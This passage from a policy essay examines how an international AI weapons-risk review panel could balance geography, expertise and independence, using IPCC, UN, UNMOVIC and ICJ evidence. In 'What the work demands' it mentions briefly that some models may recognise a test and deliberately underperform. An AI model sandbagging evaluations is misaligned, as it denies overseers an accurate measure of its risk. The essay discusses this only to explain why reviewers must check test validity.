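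Counting authors by workplace can also give odd results. Thirteen IPCC authors work at Saudi institutions, one of them at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five of the thirteen are Saudi citizens. The other eight add to the Global South's share by workplace whatever their citizenship. Nine of the 29 authors with Indian citizenship work abroad, but some of them are in Nepal and Malaysia rather than the Global North.

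### The UN panel's 40 members

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives each member's nationality and a short biography. The table sorts the members by nationality into the UN's regional groups, with Türkiye, Israel and the United States in the Western group. The last column shows how many seats each group would have if seats were proportional to its number of states.

| UN regional group | Member states | Panel members | Seats in proportion to states |
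|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 11 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 11 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 7 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 193 | 40 | 40 |

The Western group has two and a half times as many seats as its number of states would give it. But states are an odd unit for measuring balance, since Saint Kitts and Nevis counts as much as India. If seats were allocated by population, India and China alone would take about 14.

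By Tandon's definition of the Global South, 21 of the 40 members are citizens of Southern countries, or 23 if Israel and Türkiye count as Asian. Seven of the 21 hold posts in Europe or North America, and six of those seven appear to work mainly there. The seventh, Maria Ressa, is a professor at Columbia University in New York but also co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler. It is unclear from their biographies where she and two others of the 21 mainly work, so between 12 and 15 members work in the South. The Southern share is therefore 53% by citizenship and between 30% and 38% by workplace, a wider gap than in the IPCC.

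The difference is largest for Africa. Half of its eight members have posts in the United States, Canada, Switzerland or Luxembourg. One of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, is a professor in Luxembourg who also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. A count that allows one workplace per person leaves out his link to Burkina Faso.

### What each rule makes a selector do

A quota fixes the number of seats for each group. The UN Human Rights Council divides its seats among the regional groups this way, according to the Asia Pacific Forum, and the IPCC does the same for its Bureau. Someone filling a quota must take the best candidate from the right region even if a better one is available elsewhere, or leave the seat empty. Quotas are easy to check and hard to evade, but they work badly in small groups. On a review team of five, one seat for each UN region would assign every seat to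 a region before anyone considered expertise, such as knowledge of nerve agents.

A minimum share leaves selectors free to choose anyone once they have met it. The IPCC's usual minimum of two developing-country authors is only 13% of a chapter team of 15. The actual share is several times higher, so selectors must have chosen many more than the rule requires, perhaps because they had better nominations or because developing countries hold nearly two-thirds of the seats on the Bureau.

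A nationality cap stops one country from dominating but does not guarantee any region a seat. The UN panel has 40 seats and allows at most two members per nationality, so under the cap alone the Western group's 29 states could fill every seat. The cap also doesn't limit how many members work in one country. Two members are American citizens, but at least eight have posts in the United States, including a Senegalese and a Latvian who are both at Princeton. Those two fill Princeton's places under the separate cap on affiliation, as an Egyptian and a German do for ETH Zurich.

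The weakest rules require the selector only to give something due regard or consideration. The United Nations resolution on the AI panel has such a clause about countries' levels of technological development. An official could read every application from a poor country, reject them all and still comply. The clause has some force if the selector must also publish the outcome, as the IPCC's working groups do. Even a weak clause may be better than none. The OPCW's working group on AI had no regional rule for its members, and 60% of them worked in Western group countries.

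The order in which selectors apply the rules also matters. In Standring and Lidskog (2021), *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, one insider described choosing authors in three rounds. The selectors first voted for the best-qualified scientists, then added people to improve regional balance and diversity until about 80% of the places were filled. They used the remaining 20% to cover missing disciplines. A small AI panel should probably reverse the last two rounds, because a missing discipline can ruin a review and a team of five would have no seats left to add one.

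### Exposure to the weapon

One argument for giving seats to reviewers from the global South is that people there bear part of the risk if a panel wrongly accepts a state's claim that a model is safe enough. A pathogen released in one country could spread to others, and countries with few hospitals would probably fare worst. The argument assumes that people who bear a risk should have a say over it, and that a reviewer from their region gives them that say.

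A reviewer from a country probably does not give its people a say in the assessment. Members who serve in a personal capacity take no instructions from their home countries and were not elected there. Whether a model helps a chemist make a nerve agent also does not depend on who would be exposed to the agent.

A defender of geographic balance could argue that the line for "low risk" is partly a question of values, and that people in Lagos have as much right to help draw it as people in San Francisco. This is a good argument for giving every state a vote on the threshold before reviews begin, but a much weaker one for giving any region a seat on the team that checks the statistics.

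### Noticing different threats

Standring calls the argument that diversity improves knowledge "substantive" and the argument that it improves credibility "instrumental". For an AI panel, the substantive argument has three premises: threats differ between places, people who have worked in a place know its threats better, and this knowledge would change some assessments.

Climate science offers some support. In Eco-Business' *Climate science struggles with ‘blind spots’ in developing nations*, authors and outside researchers complained that an IPCC report said too little about threats in poorer countries. The report had 234 authors from 66 countries, most of them based in rich nations. Saleemul Huq, who headed a climate research centre in Bangladesh, praised the IPCC but said it had "certain blind spots". The authors' locations may not be the cause, though, because the IPCC summarises published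 research, and less of that research covers poor countries.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because rainfall differs between the Sahel and Scotland, while a model gives much the same instructions in both places. This is a strong objection to requiring a Southern tester for every test, but a weaker one to including Southern reviewers for the threat model, which depends on the obstacles an attacker would face. A reviewer from Nairobi might know that local suppliers do not check who buys laboratory equipment, or that a hospital network runs on software nobody has updated for ten years. They might also ask whether anyone had tested the model's safeguards in Swahili.

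Standring raises another difficulty, citing research on the IPCC's third working group which found that authors who count as Southern often come from academic and professional networks in the North. A Nigerian who has spent 20 years at a Canadian university may be an excellent reviewer but know little about laboratory suppliers in Lagos. A panel that wants to learn about different threats should therefore ask applicants where they have worked and on what, and give less weight to nationality.

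### Who polices a ban

Suppose states banned AI models that greatly help people make biological weapons, and the review panel's findings decided which models fell under the ban. If every reviewer came from a country with leading AI companies, those countries would be judging products they profit from. They could also keep out newcomers by judging those newcomers' models more harshly than their own. Since nobody should judge their own case, the panel would need members from countries that do not build such models.

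Those members could equally come from countries outside the Global South, such as Norway or New Zealand. Some Southern countries are also part of the industry. China builds some of the leading models, yet its two members on the UN panel count towards the Southern share. A government that gets cheap AI from an American or Chinese company also has something to lose by offending its supplier.

Most rich countries without a leading AI company are allies or close partners of the United States, and China would not regard their experts as neutral. A panel that wanted outsiders acceptable to both China and the United States would therefore have to recruit many of them from the global South. This seems the best argument for geographic balance on a panel whose findings restrict what others may build, though less so on one that only gives advice. But it requires counting members by whether their country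 has a leading AI developer, regardless of the country's income or region.

### Seeing oneself in the panel

The instrumental argument is that states comply more readily with bodies that they feel represent them. One IPCC insider told Standring and Lidskog that six well-chosen white European men could write a very good report on climate change, but that it would have "a fraction of the impact". This argument justifies seats for members from the global South only if a panel's membership affects how legitimate people think it is, and if that belief then affects what governments do.

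Researchers have tested the first step with survey experiments. Chow and Han (2022), in *Descriptive Legitimacy and International Organizations*, asked 2,557 American adults to imagine a UN investigation into the treatment of refugees waiting in Mexico to enter the United States. Each person saw photographs of one of four eight-member panels: white men, men of several races, white men and women, or men and women of several races. Some then read that the panel had found abuse and criticised American policy, while others read that it had found no abuse.

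Of those who saw the panel of white men, 39% thought the process was fair, compared with 52% of those who saw the panel mixed by both race and gender. Trust was also higher for the mixed panel, at 54% compared with 43%. Mixing the panel by race alone or gender alone mostly made no significant difference.

The mixed panel also made people more willing to accept a finding that cleared the American government. When the report cleared the government, the share who thought the outcome good for Americans rose from 44% to 57%, but it hardly changed when the report criticized the government. The same might be true of an AI panel, because outsiders will be most suspicious when it agrees that a powerful state's model is low risk.

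There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. The effect was not significant among Republicans, whose party has been more hostile to the UN. Chow and Han also do not extend their conclusions to bodies that deal with military and security issues, and a weapons-risk panel would do closely related work. Finally, the photographs varied by race and gender, while a rule on geographic balance sorts people by country.

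That last difference matters. Steinberg and McDowell (2024), in *Race, Representation, and the Legitimacy of International Organizations*, ran ten experiments in South Africa, the United States and Kenya. In the main one, they described Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the new head of the World Trade Organization, to different people as "American", "a Black American" or "a Black African". All three descriptions were true, because she is a citizen of both Nigeria and the United States.

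Black South Africans' confidence in the organisation was about 0.6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 when its leader was described as "a Black American" instead of "American". Among Black Americans the difference was 0.7 points. White South Africans' confidence barely changed, and white Americans' rose about half as much as Black Americans'. Replacing "a Black American" with "a Black African" changed very little. So the leader's race mattered to Black respondents, but the leader's region added almost nothing, even for people in Africa.

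The effect was smaller in Kenya, where race matters less in politics. It was largest, at more than one point among Black Americans, for the International Labour Organization, which few of them knew much about. A new AI panel would also be little known, so the identity of its chair might influence opinion more than it would at a famous institution. But these experiments concerned a single leader, and the fifth African member of a 40-person panel would surely attract less notice.

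The effect of diversity can depend on which group or country is represented. In *Racial Representation and Leadership at International Organizations*, Chow, Han and Li (2020) found that people considering a hypothetical case of abuse by UN peacekeepers judged an East Asian UN leader more trustworthy and competent than an African or white one. Li draws on an American experiment that varied the nationality of an International Court of Justice judge to argue that a decision-maker from a rival superpower can make a body look less legitimate. A Chinese reviewer might therefore improve the panel's standing in some countries but damage it in the United States.

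A panel's legitimacy also depends on the quality of its work. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* reports a survey experiment in four countries in which both procedure and performance affected how legitimate people thought an organisation was. A geographically balanced panel that missed a dangerous model would probably lose any trust its membership had earned.

There is much less evidence for the second step of the argument. The participants in these experiments were members of the public, not officials deciding whether to give a foreign panel a secret file. Governments can take public opinion into account, but few voters will know who reviewed a weapons-risk assessment. The United States voted against the UN panel even though two of the panel's members were American.

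A government may also not feel represented by a panel member who is its citizen. During the negotiations over the UN panel, Iran insisted that the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", according to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025). The panel's Iranian member, Hoda Heidari, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Heidari's expertise doesn't depend on the Iranian government's opinion, but the appointment is unlikely to make Iran more cooperative. If geographic balance is meant to encourage states to comply, who nominated a member may matter more to them than the member's nationality.

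### Presence and influence

A region can have much less influence than its share of seats suggests. Standring and Lidskog found that the IPCC's author teams had become more diverse, but that the makeup of its senior authors had changed less. Senior authors run the chapters, so they have more say over what goes in them.

Science in general has the same pattern. *Persistent Hierarchy in Contemporary International Collaboration* (2024) examined publications in all disciplines from more than 200 countries and found that researchers in less-developed countries tended to have lesser roles in international projects. First and last authors more often do the conceptual work, while middle authors more often do technical tasks. The equivalent on a review team would be a Kenyan member who checked the tables while an American and a Briton wrote the conclusion. A panel could guard against this by publishing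 the regional balance of its team leaders separately from that of its members.

Language barriers and time pressure make each other worse. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees said that men from the Global South who were not English speakers were silenced in IPCC meetings. The loudest participants had told the interviewee that they felt they had to push things through because the subject was so important and the deadline so close. This could easily happen in an AI review team, which would have weeks rather than the years the IPCC has. Asking every member for a written judgement before the first discussion would help, since it gives slower speakers the same space as fast ones. Interpreters would also help, but they would need permission to see the secret files.

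Two IPCC authors, Caretta and Maharaj, made the wider point in the title of their 2024 article, *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*. *Adverse Climate*, an essay that collects authors' experiences, describes barriers that limited what Global South authors could contribute to the sixth assessment. Such accounts show how this happens, which a table of nationalities cannot, but they don't show how common it was, because they come from people who chose to speak.

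The IPCC has begun to respond by hiring the consultancy EY to train authors, Bureau members and support staff in inclusion. The first session took place at a meeting of lead authors in Paris in December 2025, according to the IPCC (2026). Training may make chairs more careful about who gets to speak, but it does not give anyone the time to read a thousand papers.

An author at a rich university may have assistants to find and sort the literature, while an author at a poor one works alone. *Global Climate Excellence*, from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, describes a programme meant to narrow this gap. ICTP and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of scientific academies, recruited 57 early-career scientists from developing countries and economies in transition as "chapter scientists". They give technical and organisational help to the teams writing the seventh climate assessment.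 Wellcome, a British health charity, pays for their stipends, equipment and travel over four years.

More than 5,000 people applied for the 57 chapter scientist places. Those selected come from 28 countries, with 49% from Asia, 28% from Africa, 19% from Latin America and 4% from Oceania. The main aim of the role is to let the coordinating lead authors from developing countries take a full part in running their chapters. ICTP also expects some of the chapter scientists to become lead authors in later assessments.

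The programme's young Southern scientists help people who have the formal authority to lead but often lack the means to use it. This is a more direct remedy than adding another Southern name to the author list. One could object that it gives the young scientists yet another supporting role, which would be a fair complaint if they mostly ended up assisting Northern authors, so ICTP should publish whom they work for.

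For an AI panel, paid support of this kind would cost little compared with the tests the panel reviews. But each assistant would need access to the same files as the reviewer, and a state that had reluctantly admitted five foreign reviewers might refuse to admit five assistants as well. The panel could start by giving assistants work that doesn't require secret files, such as summarising published research on a model or checking the statistics in the open part of an assessment. Reviewers from poorer countries would then have more time for the secret material, which they would still have to read alone.

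## The shortage of qualified reviewers

A panel can achieve geographic balance only if every region has people qualified to do the work. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable AI models.

### What the work demands

Anyone judging a test needs to check whether the result reflects the model's actual ability, as well as whether the testers tried hard enough. Some models may recognise a test and could deliberately do badly on it, and a model can do misleadingly well if it memorised the answers during training.

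Understanding the weapons requires expertise in several sciences. A virologist may know little about nerve agents, and neither a virologist nor a chemist can tell whether a model has found a real weakness in a power company's network. The panel also needs statisticians who understand study design, and some reviewers need lawful access to secret material, which they cannot gain through study.

Two studies of biological risk from February 2026 show how much a reviewer with only one of these skills would miss. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory over eight weeks. Together, the tasks modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Of the novices with access to both AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6%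 of those with only the internet.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. A government could cite the laboratory trial as evidence that a model is low risk, and its critics could cite the computer study in response.

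A statistician would point out that only nine people in the laboratory trial finished the core tasks, so the result is consistent with anything from a large fall in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise. The statistician might also question the computer study's finding that novices with AI beat experts on three of four tests. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so a reviewer should check how long the novices had.

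A biologist would know that answering questions about growing cells is easier than keeping them alive. An AI tester would notice that the models in the computer study often did better alone than the novices using them, so a more skilled user could probably have got more help. In the laboratory trial, the models frequently gave the wrong DNA sequences, a mistake that newer models might not make.

### Competent as a group

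Probably no single author of these studies had all the skills either. Zhang and colleagues were a team of 19, mostly from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A review panel can also be competent by combining specialists, even if no member could do the whole job.

A panel of specialists works only if each member understands enough of the neighbouring fields to know which questions to ask. For example, a biologist might conclude that a model is safe because it cannot design DNA sequences, while an AI tester on the same panel knows that its successor can.

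The panel also needs more than one person in each field. If a good specialist misses a serious flaw one time in five, two working independently would both miss it only one time in 25. However, two who trained at the same institute might well make the same mistake.

A team with two people for each skill soon becomes large. An assessment of biological risk alone would need two AI testers, two statisticians and two biologists. If the assessment also covered chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, the team would need 12 people, and a state may not want to show its files to that many.

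### Where the people are

Nobody appears to have published a count of people qualified to review a weapons-risk assessment. The available figures cover related groups, such as AI researchers, and each leaves something out.

Government testing institutes are the obvious first place to look for qualified reviewers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members of an international network of these institutes: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Kenya is the only African member, and no member is from Latin America.

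A country can belong to this network without having many testers. The American centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also lost staff and has no permanent leader. The British government may therefore have more testers to lend than the American one, despite America's lead in AI.

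China is outside the network but has its own testers. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for frontier risks, and all 21 authors list Chinese institutions. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out that most leading models had entered an early-warning zone for biological and chemical risk. The team also acknowledged that its tests could not measure what a model might contribute over weeks of repeated use. A panel would want reviewers who are this open about the limits of a test.

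The companies that build the models are even more concentrated. The UN's panel reports that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13, which gives the two countries 88% of the total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has lower counts, 50 American and 30 Chinese, but shows the same pattern. About nine in ten notable models came from companies, so many of the people who know these models best have a conflict of interest.

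AI researchers are spread more widely. Stanford HAI's figures for 2025 show 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The United States has 42% of the total for the 21 countries in the chart. But the dataset leaves out China, which publishes more AI research than any other country, and the chart includes no African country. The figures therefore cannot be used to calculate what share of the world's AI researchers work in the Global South, however the Global South is defined.

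Most of these researchers would not be qualified, since many work in fields such as medical AI or computer vision. A country with few researchers can still have useful specialists. Saudi Arabia has only about 3,400 people in the dataset, but 15% of them, or about 500, work on security, privacy and cryptography, and some of them might be able to review a cyber assessment.

The studies of whether AI helps novices with biology come from a much smaller group. Hong's and Zhang's teams had 31 authors between them, of whom 29 listed an American organisation, one listed Oxford and one was independent. The authors' nationalities may be more varied than their workplaces. Two studies are a tiny sample, but there seems to be no wider count of who writes such research.

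Work in this field also repeatedly involves the same organisations. In October 2026 Scale published a chemistry-risk test through a partnership with the American government's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). If an American assessment relied on that test, the people who understood the test best would have helped to create it.

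AI models with open weights, which anyone can download, may help more people become qualified reviewers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open release lets regulators, researchers and civil society test a model without the developer's permission. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops such models and so has an interest in praising them. The argument is still sound, because a tester in Nairobi can learn a great deal from a model that no company can withdraw. But Tse and colleagues also note that running and modifying the largest models takes a lot of computing power, which a panel might have to provide.

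### What secrecy does to the pool

Some people with the right skills cannot see the evidence. According to UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued that evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons. Publishing the questions could help attackers, and it could spoil the test because future models might learn the answers in training. A reviewer with only the public version would be unable to check much of the assessment.

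There are no public figures on how many AI testers or weapons scientists hold security clearances, or on how many of them a foreign government would trust. In a hypothetical case, if 60 people know a weapon well, a third of them can also follow an AI test, and the state under review will admit a quarter of those, five candidates remain before considering nationality and availability. Another state might admit five different people, so the panel would need a much larger roster than any one review requires.

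Statisticians may not need to see any secrets. To check a trial like Hong's, they need only the size of each group, the number who succeeded and the analysis the researchers planned in advance. Only the panel members who review the threat model and the content of the tests would then need access to secrets.

Reviewers with security clearance may still lack information they need. The UN's panel says that even government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so a company could withhold information that the reviewed state itself has never seen.

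### How a nationality cap can leave seats empty

The effect of a nationality cap depends on how many qualified people live outside the leading countries. In an invented example, the world has 100 qualified reviewers, all citizens of the country where they live. Country A has 50 of them, B has 20, C has 10, and ten other countries have two each. Half of each group is willing to serve, which gives 25 candidates in A, ten in B, five in C and one in each of the other ten countries.

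The panel has 20 seats. Each country can fill as many seats as it has candidates, up to the cap, and adding these numbers gives the total the panel can fill.

| Cap per nationality | From A | From B | From C | From the ten others | Most the cap allows | Seats filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Four | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 20 |

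With a cap of two, four seats stay empty while 34 qualified and willing people are left out, 23 of them in country A. Raising the cap to four fills every seat.

The panel could also keep the cap at two and find more qualified people in the small countries. One more candidate from each of any four of these countries would fill the panel. Training another 50 people in country A would not help, because A has already reached its limit. A training budget should therefore go first to countries with one qualified person or none.

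A cap on panel members per country does more harm when the specialists in a field are concentrated in one country. If country A had the only three nerve-agent specialists, a cap of two would exclude at least one of them, and giving both seats to the other two would leave no room for A's AI testers.

### Balance across the roster or in every team

Suppose the panel raises its cap to four and fills all 20 seats. Five members are biologists, three from country A and one each from B and C. A review of biological risk needs two of them. The panel can choose from ten possible pairs, or seven if the two must have different nationalities.

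Suppose the panel is reviewing country B's assessment, so B's biologist has to step aside, and C's is ill. Only the three from A remain. The panel can choose any two of them if the rules require balance only across the roster, but it cannot fill the second biologist's place if every team has to be balanced too.

The UN climate convention has combined the two approaches. A draft decision on reviews of developing countries' reports, UNFCCC (2013), required that most experts, counted across all teams, come from countries outside a list of mainly developed ones. Within each team, the only balance required was between the two leaders, one from a listed country and one from an unlisted country. According to UNFCCC, the secretariat also asked experts in advance whether they were interested and available, and each team generally handled two or three reports in five days.

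A panel can have a regionally balanced roster and still divide the work unequally. A secretariat could send its American and British members to review the leading AI powers and its African members to review states with hardly any AI industry. The African members would then have no say in the findings that mattered most. The panel should therefore publish who reviewed what, by region, once the reviews are over.

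### When balance costs expertise

In the example with a cap of two, geographic balance leaves the panel four reviewers short. Balance can also make the panel less able when every seat is full. If ability were spread evenly among the 50 willing candidates, the best 20 would include about ten from country A. A cap of four would replace about six of these with lower-ranked candidates.

How much a cap weakens the panel depends on how much better the people it excludes are than their replacements. If the 40th-best candidate can spot a badly designed trial as reliably as the tenth, the panel loses very little. But if only a dozen people in the world can do the work well, even a loose cap may exclude someone the panel cannot replace.

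Sometimes the reviewer who improves geographic balance is also the better expert. The UN's panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A tester who speaks one of these languages may therefore find weaknesses that others miss.

Balance is also easier to achieve when not every seat needs an AI specialist. In the invented example, suppose the 100 people are AI testers and the panel needs only eight of them. Even a cap of two leaves 16 to choose from. The other 12 seats can go to weapons scientists and statisticians, who probably live in a wider range of countries than people who test frontier models. The OPCW already had a board of chemical weapons experts and recruited AI specialists from outside it.

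A larger roster also helps, but only if the cap does not stop it from growing. Doubling the seats from 20 to 40 while keeping a cap of two would still produce 16 members. The roster could instead list all 50 willing people, with no fixed number of seats, and limit how often reviewers from one country are chosen.

### The inspectors who trained for Iraq

The United Nations once had to build a large and varied roster of weapons experts quickly. In December 1999 the Security Council created UNMOVIC, a commission to inspect Iraq for banned weapons. Its first training course lasted a month and produced 44 inspectors from 19 countries, according to Devenport's *Arms Inspectors Ready for Business* (2000).

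UNMOVIC's *Ninth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) records that by May 2002, after five courses, the roster had 230 trained experts of 44 nationalities. More than 80 of them had also taken specialised courses. That November the roster had about 300 inspectors, according to a briefing published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, which had 33 inspectors of its own. The commission expected to have only 80 to 100 people in Iraq by the end of the year, so it had trained at least three people for every place. The roster eventually listed 350 experts from more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *Iraq*.

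This is good evidence that training can expand a roster without confining it to a few countries. But the number of nationalities does not show how evenly places were shared, since one country could have supplied 50 inspectors and another only one. The training also seems to have built on existing expertise. It taught people to inspect sites in Iraq, and a month would be too short to train a virologist from scratch. A similar course for an AI panel could teach virologists how AI tests work, or teach AI testers what a laboratory trial can prove.

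Trained people also leave. After inspections stopped and more staff resigned, UNMOVIC's advisers noted that experts "once dispersed, were difficult to reassemble at short notice", UN News reported. An AI panel would lose people faster if companies could offer its best trainees several times the salary. It would also have to keep retraining those who stayed. Regular work would help, since handling a case every few months gives reviewers a reason to stay and keep their skills current.

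The climate convention is a more recent example. UNFCCC's *Experts Gear Up for New Wave of Climate Reports* warned of a "pressing need" for new reviewers and announced an online course open to any expert. Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025) reports that the programme had certified 1,700 reviewers by June 2025. According to EnviroNews Nigeria, the secretariat completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025 with just over 300 experts. It therefore seems to have trained far more people than it used.

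When the UNFCCC's senior reviewers met in May 2026, 87 of the 105 people invited took part, with a balance between developed and developing countries, according to its *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026). But climate reviewers do not need to know how to make a pathogen, and an online course open to anyone could not include secret material.

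### Pairing, secondment and pay

Pairing reviewers is a cheaper way to pass on skills. A panel could put an experienced AI tester with a weapons scientist who is new to AI, so that each learns from the other during a real review. However, the less experienced partner may simply agree with the other, leaving the panel without a second independent opinion. The state under review would also have to admit both reviewers, and it may not want its secrets used to train a foreigner, so new reviewers could start with assessments that contain little secret material.

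Prospective reviewers could also learn before they join. The UN's panel suggests technical secondments, in which a regulator spends time working at another institution. A scientist from Ghana, for example, could gain practical experience by spending six months at the British institute. The host would need time to teach, which the shrinking American centre may not have. The international network of institutes has agreed its first guidance on good testing, which could serve as a syllabus for places that cannot arrange a secondment.

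Qualified people must also be willing to review. *Results of the survey for experts and national focal points* (Brender, 2024) found that 92% of 104 respondents said they would help to review climate reports. Most of them had already done such work, however, so the figure is weak evidence about people who had never volunteered.

Money probably matters more to people at poorer institutions. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, warned that the UN's unpaid AI panel might struggle to recruit experts in the Global South who were already short of resources, which could lower the quality of the work. The panel did not lack applicants, but well under half of its members work in the South, which is at least consistent with the warning.

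In the invented example, paying reviewers could fill the empty seats. If pay raised the share willing to serve in the ten small countries from half to three-quarters, those countries would supply 15 reviewers instead of ten. With a cap of two per country, A, B and C would supply six more, giving the panel 21 candidates for its 20 seats. Paying 20 reviewers $10,000 a month for three months would cost $600,000, or 6% of the American testing centre's annual budget.

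A panel that is still short of reviewers can limit which assessments get a full review. The French testing institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start with light tests and go deeper only where they find a warning sign. Similarly, two reviewers could read every assessment and call in a full team only when something looked wrong. They would miss some problems, but if every assessment needed a full team, most might never be reviewed.

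### The objection to token seats

Some people will object that a panel should choose the best reviewers, whatever their nationality. AEI comes close to this objection when it asks whether the UN's AI initiatives are meant to produce the best research or to serve "a much less focused distributional objective". On this view, a member chosen for nationality takes the place of someone who might have found a mistake. A weak member also gives the state under review an excuse to reject the panel's finding. If four reviewers conclude that a trial was too small and the fifth cannot explain why, the government can quote the fifth to the press.

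In a team of five, an unqualified member is a serious worry, whether that person was chosen for geographic balance or is a government lawyer from a rich country. A good reviewer who also improves the balance does not raise this worry. The panel can avoid most of the problem by giving every candidate the same competence test before considering where they come from. There seems to be no published study of whether geographic balance weakens technical findings, so critics and supporters are both partly guessing.

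If nobody from a region passes the test, the panel faces a difficult choice. Lowering the standard would create the token seat that critics fear, but leaving the region out could make the shortage permanent. The panel could instead take on a promising candidate from the region as a paid trainee, who would work on the parts of a review that the state allows but have no say in its conclusion. After two or three reviews, the trainee could retake the test.

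## Whether reviewers favour the state or company they come from

A reviewer can be fully competent and still favour the government or company that pays them. International bodies usually address this concern by calling their experts independent, but that can mean either that nobody tells them what to conclude or that they have no stake in the conclusion.

An engineer who owns shares in an AI company will lose money if the panel finds its model dangerous, even if the company never gives the engineer instructions. A retired chemist with no financial stake might still take orders from an embassy out of loyalty.

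### What the personal-capacity rule leaves out

The personal-capacity rule deals only with instructions. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI have the legal status of "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the United Nations preliminary report. "Other source" usefully includes employers and donors. But a member can keep this promise and still have a salary that depends on what the panel concludes.

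A civil servant who serves on a panel during two years' leave from a defence ministry takes no orders from the ministry in that time. But the official will return there afterwards, and the people who decide on promotions will remember a report that embarrassed them. The official has a lot at stake when the panel reviews their own country, and usually little when it reviews another.

A professor whose laboratory runs on a ministry grant has some reason to go easy on a state's weapons-risk assessment, even though professors look more independent because they are used to saying what they think. The grant comes up for renewal, and the jobs of several junior researchers may depend on it. The reason is strong if the interior ministry both wrote the assessment and pays for the grant, but weak if the grant comes from the agriculture ministry instead.

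A French engineer at an American AI company has an interest in any assessment of that company's models, whether the French, Japanese or Brazilian government wrote it. The engineer also has an interest in assessments of competitors' models, because the company would benefit from a finding that a rival's model helps people make bombs. A rule based only on nationality would not cover either conflict of interest.

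### How judges vote on their own state

Courts provide some of the best evidence on whether appointees favour the side that chose them, because many judges vote in public. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) settles legal disputes between states. It has 15 permanent judges, each from a different country. A state with no judge of its nationality on the bench can appoint an extra "ad hoc" judge for the case. The court's statute requires both kinds of judge to be impartial.

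*An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (Ma and Guo, 2017) examined the 18 cases between 2005 and 2016 in which the court voted on the substance of a dispute. It classed each judge's vote as favouring the state that brought the case or the state that defended it. Thirty-five judges had a link to one of the two sides, nearly all as ad hoc judges, and 31 of them (89%) voted for their own side. The other judges split almost evenly, with 119 votes for the states bringing cases and 116 for the states defending them.

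In all four exceptions, the court was unanimous, so a judge who supported the appointing state would have been alone. In the remaining cases, all 27 judges voted for their own side.

Earlier studies that Ma and Guo cite found much the same. Posner and de Figueiredo found that judges voted for their own state about 90% of the time in cases from 1946 to 2004. Suh's study of cases between 1922 and 1967, which includes the ICJ's predecessor, found that about 91% of ad hoc judges supported their governments. Among permanent judges, who may feel less indebted to a government, about 70% still did.

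These figures do not prove that appointment changes a judge's mind, because a government choosing an ad hoc judge will look for a lawyer who already shares its view of the law. The figures could be much the same even if every judge voted sincerely.

Studies of arbitration, in which each side typically appoints one of three arbitrators, have the same problem. Albert Jan van den Berg (2010), in *Dissenting Opinions by Party-Appointed Arbitrators in Investment Arbitration*, found 34 dissents in about 150 decisions, nearly all written by the losing side's appointee. Sergio Puig and Anton Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, dealt with the selection problem by giving arbitration professionals an imaginary case and varying at random which side had appointed them. The professionals tended to favour that side, although nobody had picked them for their opinions, so selection is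 probably not the whole explanation.

Judges may also favour one side when their own state is not involved. Posner and de Figueiredo found that they favoured states resembling their own in wealth, culture and political system. Ma and Guo found no such effect for wealth or democracy in the newer cases. They conclude that judges favour states that share their language, but the evidence is thin. Judges whose country shared a language with the defending state supported it in 11 of 14 votes, but those whose country shared a language with the state bringing the case supported it in only seven of 16.

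Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, placed the judges on a scale according to their votes in divided decisions up to January 2023, and compared this with a scale of how countries vote in the UN General Assembly. The judges divided along similar lines to their home states. This may be more worrying for a review panel than the home-state figures, because barring reviewers from their own country's file would not prevent it.

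### From a vote to a written finding

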